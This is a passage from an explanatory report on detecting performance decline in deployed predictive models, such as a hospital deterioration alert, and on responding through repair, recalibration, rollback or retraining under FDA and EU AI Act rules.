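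This method is slow to detect a later fall in performance because it averages over the whole period since release. If the ward model works well for 100 days before its sensitivity falls to 65%, the good results dilute the bad ones, and the alarm comes about 127 days after the fall. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. With a new test each day and a δ of 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 days. To guarantee an average of a year, the hospital would have to set δ at 1/365.

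The hospital can reasonably use two alarms. The simple test, run on each batch of 50 events, would trigger an investigation and raise about four false alarms a year. An alarm from the stricter test would support a decision to restrict or withdraw the model. For group B, where even the simple test takes 50 days, the hospital should keep reviewing missed patients' notes, as it does for small groups before release.

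### Adding estimated outcomes to a few true ones

Sometimes outcomes are expensive as well as late. In the infrared inspection of composite panels, finding a panel's true condition might require a slow ultrasound examination that the company can afford for only a few panels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many estimated ones.

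Suppose a second model estimates the outcomes of 1,000 panels, and its estimates imply that the inspection model is wrong on 12% of them. On another 100 panels with ultrasound results, the second model's estimates imply an error rate of 10%, but the true rate is 15%. The second model understates the error rate by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. The correction works even if the second model is poor, but the estimate is then less precise.

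Zhang and colleagues tested this on increasingly noisy images, with one true outcome and 15 estimated ones at each step. The error rate passed the limit at about step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the true outcomes. A monitor that used no true outcomes raised no alarm during the period examined. Zhang and colleagues accepted a false-alarm risk of up to 25%, which is high for a safety alarm.

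The method requires true outcomes from a random sample of current cases. If inspectors used ultrasound only on suspicious panels, the correction would be wrong for the other panels. The ward would gain little from the method because the hospital learns every patient's outcome within about a day.

### What inputs alone cannot show

Several methods try to estimate performance without any new outcomes. Like the input tests, they cannot detect a pure concept shift. Suppose the model receives exactly the same readings on a day in March and a day in September, but a new infection in September makes some patients deteriorate without warning signs:

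| | Deteriorations among the 27 with an alert | Deteriorations among the 173 without | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| September | 8 | 6 | 8 / 14 = 57% |

The inputs are identical, so the scores are too. Any program that receives only inputs and scores must give the same result on both days, and is wrong on at least one of them. A method without labels can work only if it assumes that P(Y|X) has stayed the same or changed in a known way.

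### Confidence and reweighting

The easiest estimate uses the model's own probabilities. On an average day, the 200 probabilities add up to 10, and those of the 27 patients with alerts add up to 8. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected sensitivity is 8 / 10, or 80%. If the mix of patients changes and the patients with alerts account for only 6.5 of the 10, the estimate falls to 65%, a day before any outcomes arrive.

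This assumes that the probabilities are still right, which is part of what the hospital wants to check. The transfer model that Kopanitsa followed lost much of its calibration within six months of release. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, say that such methods can work in some settings but offer no guarantees.

Reweighting uses old outcomes instead. Suppose the model found 170 of 200 deteriorating patients under 80 in the silent trial, and 70 of 100 aged 80 or over. The share of ward patients aged 80 or over has since doubled from 20% to 40%. Each older patient in the trial now counts 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 times, and each younger one 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 times. The estimated sensitivity is

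(170 × 0.75 + 70 × 2) / (200 × 0.75 + 100 × 2) = 267.5 / 350 = 76%.

Reweighting assumes that patients with the same data have the same risk as before, and that the old records include enough patients like the new ones. It cannot correct for a kind of patient missing from the trial, such as patients on a new heart surgery ward. Leest and colleagues add that data faults and real changes can occur together, and that an estimate that allows for only one can be inaccurate.

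### WATCH, which needs outcomes for its main alarm

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a sequential test. Once a case's outcome is known, the program measures the prediction's error and ranks it among the errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.

The program then bets play money that the ranks are uneven. If it bets on large errors, its money can grow to as much as 1.5 times the previous amount when the new error is among the largest 5%, and can fall by up to half when the error is among the smallest 5%. When nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, so a hundredfold gain justifies an alarm. Reweighting the earlier errors stops the program from raising an alarm merely because the ward has more patients over 80.

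This main test needs labels. A secondary test uses only the inputs, so it can detect only changes in them. It starts the reweighting and helps explain an alarm. If both tests detect a change, the patients have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main test does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on three datasets in which that relation changed, at the same 1% false-alarm limit. The average number of cases before an alarm was:

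| Data | WATCH | Same betting test without reweighting | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Detection was faster because of the betting test, which was just as fast without reweighting. Reweighting helped in a separate experiment, where the unweighted test raised an alarm over a harmless change in the inputs and WATCH did not.

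Three years earlier, Podkopaev and Ramdas had found in simulations that unweighted betting tests often missed slow declines and gave similar results for harmless and harmful changes. They also warned that the evidence can fade once poor performance becomes normal. Their own test is better for a hospital that has to show performance fell below a stated limit, though a betting test may warn earlier of a sudden change.

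The guarantee for WATCH requires that, once the set of earlier cases is known, their order must not help predict the next case. Early versions of the paper left out this condition. Daily scores on a ward break it, because a patient's readings today resemble yesterday's. Using only one score from each hospital stay would come closer to meeting it.

### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that needs no new outcomes. The developer trains the model so that its last layer describes a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The program draws many versions of the model from that range and records, for each batch of familiar cases, the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. After release, it repeats the calculation on new cases and raises an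 alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than in, for example, 90% of the familiar batches.

The idea is that versions of the model which agree on familiar patients will differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data are consistent with more than one answer. The theory assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Even then, more disagreement implies more errors only if disagreement rises enough relative to the change in the inputs.

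With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected 99% of harmful changes in lymph node images from different hospitals, 74% in a set of everyday photographs and 69% in heart disease records. The heart disease figure varied widely across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. A classifier test of the inputs detected 98% in the heart disease records but only 4% in the photographs. No method was best on all three datasets.

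Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and used it on older patients, accuracy clearly dropped and D3M detected the change. Every other method they tried also detected it, so this was an easy test. A hospital that buys its model would need the supplier to build D3M into it.

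### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict, from a patient's inputs, how large the first model's error will be. They use these predictions only to flag cases where a large error is probable. They then track the share of flagged cases with a sequential test based on Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

Suppose that at release the second model flagged 10% of cases as likely to have large errors from the first model. The flags were wrong for 2% of all cases and right for the other 8%. The second model now flags 18%. If wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 16% have large errors, twice the share correctly flagged at release. The central assumption is that wrong flags have not increased. If a new ward's patients are unusual enough for the second model to flag, but the first model handles them well, wrong flags will increase and the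 alarm will be false.

In tests on four datasets with thousands of artificial changes, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. However, the team judged each method by its own definition of harm. The first method's definition counted 41% of the changes as harmful, compared with only 17% for averaging, so false alarms were easier for the first method to avoid.

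A test on US census data used the same definition for both methods. Models trained in one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and later years. Averaging detected 1% of harmful changes. The new method detected 48%, with 2% false alarms, so it still missed about half.

An alarm from any of these label-free methods is a good reason to look at outcomes sooner or to review patients' notes, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still works. The methods are most valuable for the corrosion planner, where a warning would otherwise take years. On the ward, the outcomes that can confirm or refute an alarm begin to arrive the next day.

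### How the alert spoils its own evidence

The calculations so far assume that the recorded outcomes are the ones the model was built to predict. This stops being true once staff act on the alerts, because alerts for patients they rescue are then recorded as false. The same bias affected the old rule during the silent trial.

Suppose staff answer the 8 correct alerts on an average day and prevent 4 of the deteriorations. The old rule, which runs in the background, would have flagged 3 of those 4 patients:

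| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 10 | 6 |
| Found by the model | 8 (80%) | 4 (67%) |
| Found by the old rule | 7 (70%) | 4 (67%) |
| Precision of the model's alerts | 8 / 27 = 30% | 4 / 27 = 15% |

The model now appears to fail claim 1 and to be no better than the rule. The hospital would then follow the action it set for that claim and withdraw a model that saves four patients a day. Conversely, if nurses stopped answering alerts, the measured sensitivity would rise from 67% to 80%, and the hospital might mistake this for an improvement.

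The response to a false alert can also make it look correct. If doctors move 3 of the 19 patients with false alerts to intensive care as a precaution, the hospital will record those alerts as successes. The hospital therefore can't assume that the bias always goes in one direction or stays the same as staff gain or lose trust in the alert.

### Monitoring patients who received only standard care

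Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, 2022) examine whether a hospital can monitor only the patients whom staff did not treat in response to an alert. Treatment has not altered these patients' outcomes, but most of them have low scores, so their overall error rate or AUROC would be misleading. Feng and colleagues instead check calibration among untreated patients with similar scores.

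This comparison is valid if the decision to treat depends only on the score and other recorded facts. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded facts, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if doctors consistently treat the sickest patients, perhaps only 15% of the untreated patients with a 20% score will deteriorate, but a later rise to 22% would still indicate that something had changed.

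Too much trust in the model can hide such a change. In one simulation, staff treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risks changed mainly among high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded fact just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

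On real surgical records, the method raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic about a model that predicts nausea after operations. For the ward alert, the method could monitor calibration but not sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the treated patients that the method leaves out.

### Three ways to recover the missing outcomes

The hospital can ask doctors to judge what would have happened without treatment. On an average day in the example, 23 patients have an alert but do not deteriorate. Suppose two doctors review a random 100 such cases from one month, without seeing the scores, and conclude that 17 would have deteriorated. Counting these patients, about 4 a day, as correct alerts gives an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a range of about 76% to 83% from sampling error alone. The doctors' errors add to the uncertainty, since nobody can check their judgments and the notes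 may reveal that there was an alert. They should also review some treated patients without alerts, because routine rounds prevent deteriorations too.

An easier remedy is to count urgent treatment as part of the outcome. The 4 rescued patients then count as events, but so does anyone treated only because of an alert. If staff gave urgent treatment to 5 patients who would have stayed well, the measured sensitivity would be 13 / 15, or 87%. If the true sensitivity then fell to 65%, the measured figure would still be 77%, above the limit in claim 1. Counting treatment only when a patient's vital signs had already crossed a fixed danger threshold would reduce this error, but it would leave out patients whom staff treated earlier.

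Randomly withholding some alerts gives the most direct evidence. Feng and colleagues mention this option for cases where it is ethical. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would withhold 81 in a month, about 24 of them for patients on course to deteriorate. It could then estimate the precision as 30%, give or take 10 points. But staff normally rescue half of such patients when alerted, so about 12 patients who could have been saved would deteriorate.

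Withholding alerts cannot be justified once the hospital has good evidence that they help. It is easier to justify before anyone knows whether they do, provided an ethics committee approves and the usual nursing rounds continue. During a staged release, the hospital can choose at random which wards receive the alerts first and compare them with the wards still waiting, which lose no protection they already had.

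With the corrosion planner, the airline could randomise more safely by keeping a random tenth of the places with low corrosion forecasts on their original inspection dates. Some of these inspections would be unnecessary, but they would expose nobody to extra danger and would reveal missed corrosion years earlier than the postponed inspections.

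## Responding to an alarm: repair, retrain, restrict or roll back

An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. A drop in recorded lactate results could come from a renamed laboratory code, healthier patients, or doctors ordering the test less often. Relinking the code fixes only the first of these.

### The order of work

Staff protect patients first and then look for the cause, starting with the quickest checks:

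1. Make the process safe. Nurses apply the old scoring rule to every patient whose score is missing or clearly wrong. If the scores are only doubtful, nurses can answer alerts from both the model and the rule.
2. Look for a data fault. An engineer picks 20 patients and compares each value the model received with the laboratory's own system or the bedside monitor. The engineer also reads the log of software and equipment changes from the days before the alarm.
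3. Check whether the population has changed. Staff compare current patients with those in the silent trial, and calculate the model's sensitivity separately for each group.
4. Check whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Staff take patients with similar scores and compare how many deteriorate now with how many did before release.

Answering both sets of alerts is a temporary measure. If the two methods never raised the same false alert, the wards would get about 46 alerts a day instead of 27.

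The second step should include outcomes as well as inputs. When the US introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives this as an example of a change in incentives that can disrupt a sepsis model.

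Part of the third step requires only arithmetic. In the silent trial, the model found 85% of deteriorating patients under 80 and 70% of those 80 or over. Even if every deteriorating patient were now 80 or over, its sensitivity would be 70%, so a shift in age cannot by itself explain a fall to 65%.

Staff will sometimes find nothing wrong, because the simple performance test raises about four false alarms a year. If the next 50 deteriorations look normal, staff can close the alarm and keep a record of it.

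### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Response | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Repair the data and rescore the affected patients | Link a new laboratory code to the old input |
| The event becomes more or less common | Recalibrate, then review the threshold | A bad influenza season |
| New kind of patient | Restrict the model's use until it passes a test on them | A heart surgery ward opens |
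| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | Retrain, and meanwhile use whichever method finds more patients | A new treatment |
| Faulty release | Roll back | Version 2 runs with the wrong threshold |
| Staff respond differently | Change the training or staffing and leave the model alone | Nurses put off answering alerts |

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, matches causes to responses in much the same way. It recommends recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining after doctors adopt a new therapy. Its supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when new records software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Changing the model's inputs solved the problem.

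Two causes of declining accuracy can overlap. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) describes algorithms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that first became less accurate because of a new system of diagnostic codes in 2015. The center then acquired several hospitals, and an influx of suburban patients reduced the algorithms' accuracy again. Correcting for the new codes would not have solved the second problem.

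Recalibration is quick, but it can change the number of alerts. Suppose influenza doubles the share of patients who deteriorate from 5% to 10%, while the sick patients look the same as before. Recalibration then multiplies each patient's odds of deteriorating by

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.1,

so a score of 12% becomes 22%. The ranking of patients stays the same. But if the threshold stays at 20%, everyone with an old score above about 11% now gets an alert. The wards already receive 34 alerts a day in such a season, so the lead ward doctor has to decide whether nurses can answer more or whether to raise the threshold.

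### Why the cause affects the estimate

While outcomes are still missing, the hospital may want to estimate how well the model works now. Leest and colleagues show that this estimate can be badly wrong if staff assume the wrong cause. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. They estimated its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision in one number between 0 and 1, from earlier customers whose decisions they knew.

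They simulated a change in the population by adding more customers who listened very little. To simulate a failed data join like the one described earlier, they set the recorded listening of a random half of customers to zero. They then compared two established methods.

The first method, importance weighting, is the reweighting described earlier. It assumes that customers with the same data still behave the same way. The second, optimal transport, pairs current records with old ones so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible. It then assigns each current customer the known outcome from the paired old record. This assumes that the recorded values have changed but the customers' behaviour has not.

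The average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed data join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In the old data, customers with zero activity had stopped listening, and many of them left. After the failed join, many customers with a recorded zero were still listening. Importance weighting treated them like the customers who had stopped, so its estimate was wrong. When customers really did lose interest, optimal transport made the opposite mistake by giving them the outcomes of more active customers.

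When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A hospital that guesses the cause could therefore make a poor estimate worse.

Leest and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in one test. They first copy the known faults into the old records. If 60% of current customers have no recorded age, for example, they delete ages from the old records at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live software does. Next, they reweight the old records to match current customers, using only data that the faults have not affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Rerunning the test without one of the faults shows how much repairing it would help.

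On the ward, suppose a new laboratory code has removed many lactate results, and the share of patients aged 80 or over has doubled. The hospital could get these results from its old records:

| Conditions copied into the old records | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Older patients only | 76% |
| Older patients and missing lactate | 68% |

Repairing the feed would recover 8 points and bring the model back above the 75% in claim 1 without retraining. If the last 50 outcomes show a sensitivity of 65%, the remaining 3 points could easily be chance, because that estimate is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

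On the streaming data with missing values, the combined test's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for importance weighting and 13 for assuming no change. The combined test was usually the best method, but on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

The test can also help staff decide what to repair first. In a simulated 12-week case with five faults, a failed join affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have helped. A change to the list of payment types did more damage. In week 9, the most useful repair was to correct the currency units, but a version of the test that did not account for the change in population scored that repair as slightly harmful.

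The method's main weakness is that someone has to identify the faults first. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in their main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. The estimates got worse when some faults were not identified. The test missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled and the researchers could not establish why. The method also relies on the measurement times and match flags recommended earlier for the input checks.

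### Working out the harm before withdrawing the model

If sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, the wards miss 1.5 more patients a day. Suppose outcomes take two days to arrive and be confirmed, detection takes five days, and managers need half a day to decide. If alerts stop altogether, the 8 patients a day whom the model would have found are at risk, but an hourly check can reveal the failure almost at once:

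| Stage | Sensitivity falls to 65% | Alerts stop |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for outcomes | 2 days: 3 patients | Not needed |
| Detecting the problem | 5 days: 7.5 patients | Up to 1 hour: 0.3 patients |
| Deciding | Half a day: 0.75 patients | 15 minutes: 0.1 patients |
| Switching to the rule | 45 minutes: 0.05 patients | 45 minutes: 0.25 patients |
| Total | About 11 patients | Less than 1 patient |

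The hospital would save almost none of the 11 patients by switching faster, but it would save 1.5 by confirming outcomes a day sooner. When alerts stop, speed matters at every stage, and without the hourly check a full day could pass before anyone noticed.

The hourly check has to test the whole system, because a server can respond normally while every patient receives a score of zero. The hospital can send the record of an invented, very sick patient through the software every hour and confirm that an alert reaches a test screen.

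Withdrawing the model also recovers less than the table might suggest. At 65% sensitivity, the model finds 6.5 patients a day and the old rule finds 7, so switching saves only half a patient a day. If the alarm is false, the model still finds 8, and switching costs one patient a day. If *q* is the probability that the fall is real, withdrawal is better when

0.5 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3.

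A single alarm from the simple test may not reach that level. If a real fall of this size occurs in one of every 20 blocks of 50 events, the test raises a true alarm in 4% of blocks and a false one in almost 5%, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. Staff should spend a day looking for the cause before they withdraw the model. If the alarm is real, the delay affects half a patient on average. The calculation assumes the rule still works as well as before.

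### Michigan's sepsis alert in April 2020

Three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 patient arrived at the University of Michigan's hospital, nurses reported too many alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, and the hospital turned the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made this decision, attribute the problem to changes in the patients. They write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

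Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared a week that fell three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with one that fell three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

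Part of that increase came from cancelled operations, which left fewer low-risk patients in hospital. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 / 6,634). The rest must have come from sicker patients, more false alerts or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures support the nurses' complaint about workload but don't show whether the model had become less accurate.

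The hospital was probably right to act before it knew the cause. In the earlier test at Michigan, only 7% of sepsis patients had both an alert and a delay in receiving antibiotics, so turning off the alerts put few patients at risk. Withdrawing the fictional ward alert would do more harm, because it finds one patient a day whom the old rule misses.

### A rollback from decision to return

Suppose the laboratory updates its software on Tuesday night and starts sending lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L. At 7:40 on Wednesday, ten minutes after the daily run, the engineer on duty sees that the median lactate has risen ninefold on every ward. The wards have 61 alerts, above the limit of 50 that justifies a rollback.

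At 7:50, the engineer decides to withdraw the model and notes the time and the reason. The engineer already suspects the cause and could try to write a conversion immediately, but an untested repair to a live system could make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

The engineer first saves the morning's inputs, scores and settings for the investigation and stops all automatic updates. Version 1 of the model would receive the same faulty lactate values, so the engineer chooses the old rule, which uses only vital signs. The screens switch to the rule, shown under its own label, at 8:05, and the last ward confirms the change at 8:30.

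The 61 alerts are still on nurses' lists. Some may be correct, so nobody deletes them all at once. A doctor first sees the patients whom the rule also flags, then checks the others and clears the alerts that were caused only by the wrong units.

Later that morning, the engineer tests a conversion on stored records and rescores Wednesday's patients, which produces 28 alerts. The stored inputs show that Tuesday's run was normal, so only one day's scores were faulty. Staff remove the faulty scores from the monitoring statistics to keep them from causing another alarm.

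On Thursday, the repaired system runs without showing its scores to the wards. The engineer confirms that the fixed test cases give the stored results, that 20 lactate values match the laboratory's, and that the number of alerts is normal. The data engineer and the lead ward doctor then approve the restart for Friday.

This quick return is reasonable because the model and the patients have not changed, so the evidence from the silent trial still applies. If the hospital had withdrawn the model because its sensitivity fell, one normal day with 10 deteriorations would prove very little. The hospital would need another 300 deteriorations, or about a month of silent running, to show that sensitivity was above 75% again.

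### How retraining can go wrong

An outdated model can do harm too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

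Retraining is slow, however. After a new treatment arrives, the hospital needs 100 days to collect 1,000 deteriorations and another 30 for a silent trial. During those four months, it has to protect patients another way, such as by restricting the model or returning to the rule.

The new training data may also reflect rescues prompted by the model's own alerts. On the average day described earlier, rescues cut the recorded share of flagged patients who deteriorate from 30% to 15%. A model retrained on these records would estimate such patients' risk at half its real level, and many would no longer get an alert. Nurses would then reach them late and more would deteriorate, so the next retraining would raise their scores again. The hospital can avoid this by using the doctors' review of treated patients to correct the recorded outcomes before retraining.

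Testing many versions of a model on the same patients makes the best one look better than it is. With 300 deteriorations, measured sensitivity typically varies by 2.3 percentage points by chance. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions and their errors were independent, the highest measured sensitivity would be about 4 points too high. The overestimate would be smaller in practice because all the versions are tested on the same patients, but the final test should still use new patients.

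Small losses can also add up. Suppose the hospital accepts any new version whose sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points lower than the last one's. After five updates, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 70%, the old rule's level, even though every version passed. The hospital should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the one it replaces.

A retrained model has to pass all the release checks again, including those for bias and explanations, because the earlier evidence describes a different model. Relying on earlier results is dangerous, as Amsterdam found when the bias in its reweighted model reversed on new applications. The rollback also needs a new rehearsal because the previous version is now one of the fallbacks.

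### What regulators allow

In the US, a supplier generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the supplier get that permission in advance. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The supplier can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

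The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommended testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. If a change failed the agreed tests and the plan itself was at fault, the manufacturer was to record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asked whether there would be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

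One of its examples resembles the ward alert. A manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original. The plan covers this change, so the manufacturer does not need to submit a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan does not cover that use, so the manufacturer has to apply again. Extending the ward alert's forecast from 24 to 48 hours would probably raise the same problem.

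The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an FDA-authorised plan can face legal action. Plans may allow different changes at different hospitals, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier's plan covers retraining on local patients. Other countries may adopt similar rules. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

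The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, a high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

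Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This matters most to a hospital that wants to retrain a purchased model itself. For the ward alert, these rules take effect with the other high-risk duties in August 2028. From then, retraining the alert on local patients without the supplier could make the hospital its provider. Restoring the lactate feed to the units in the supplier's instructions should not, because it returns the system to the condition the supplier assessed.
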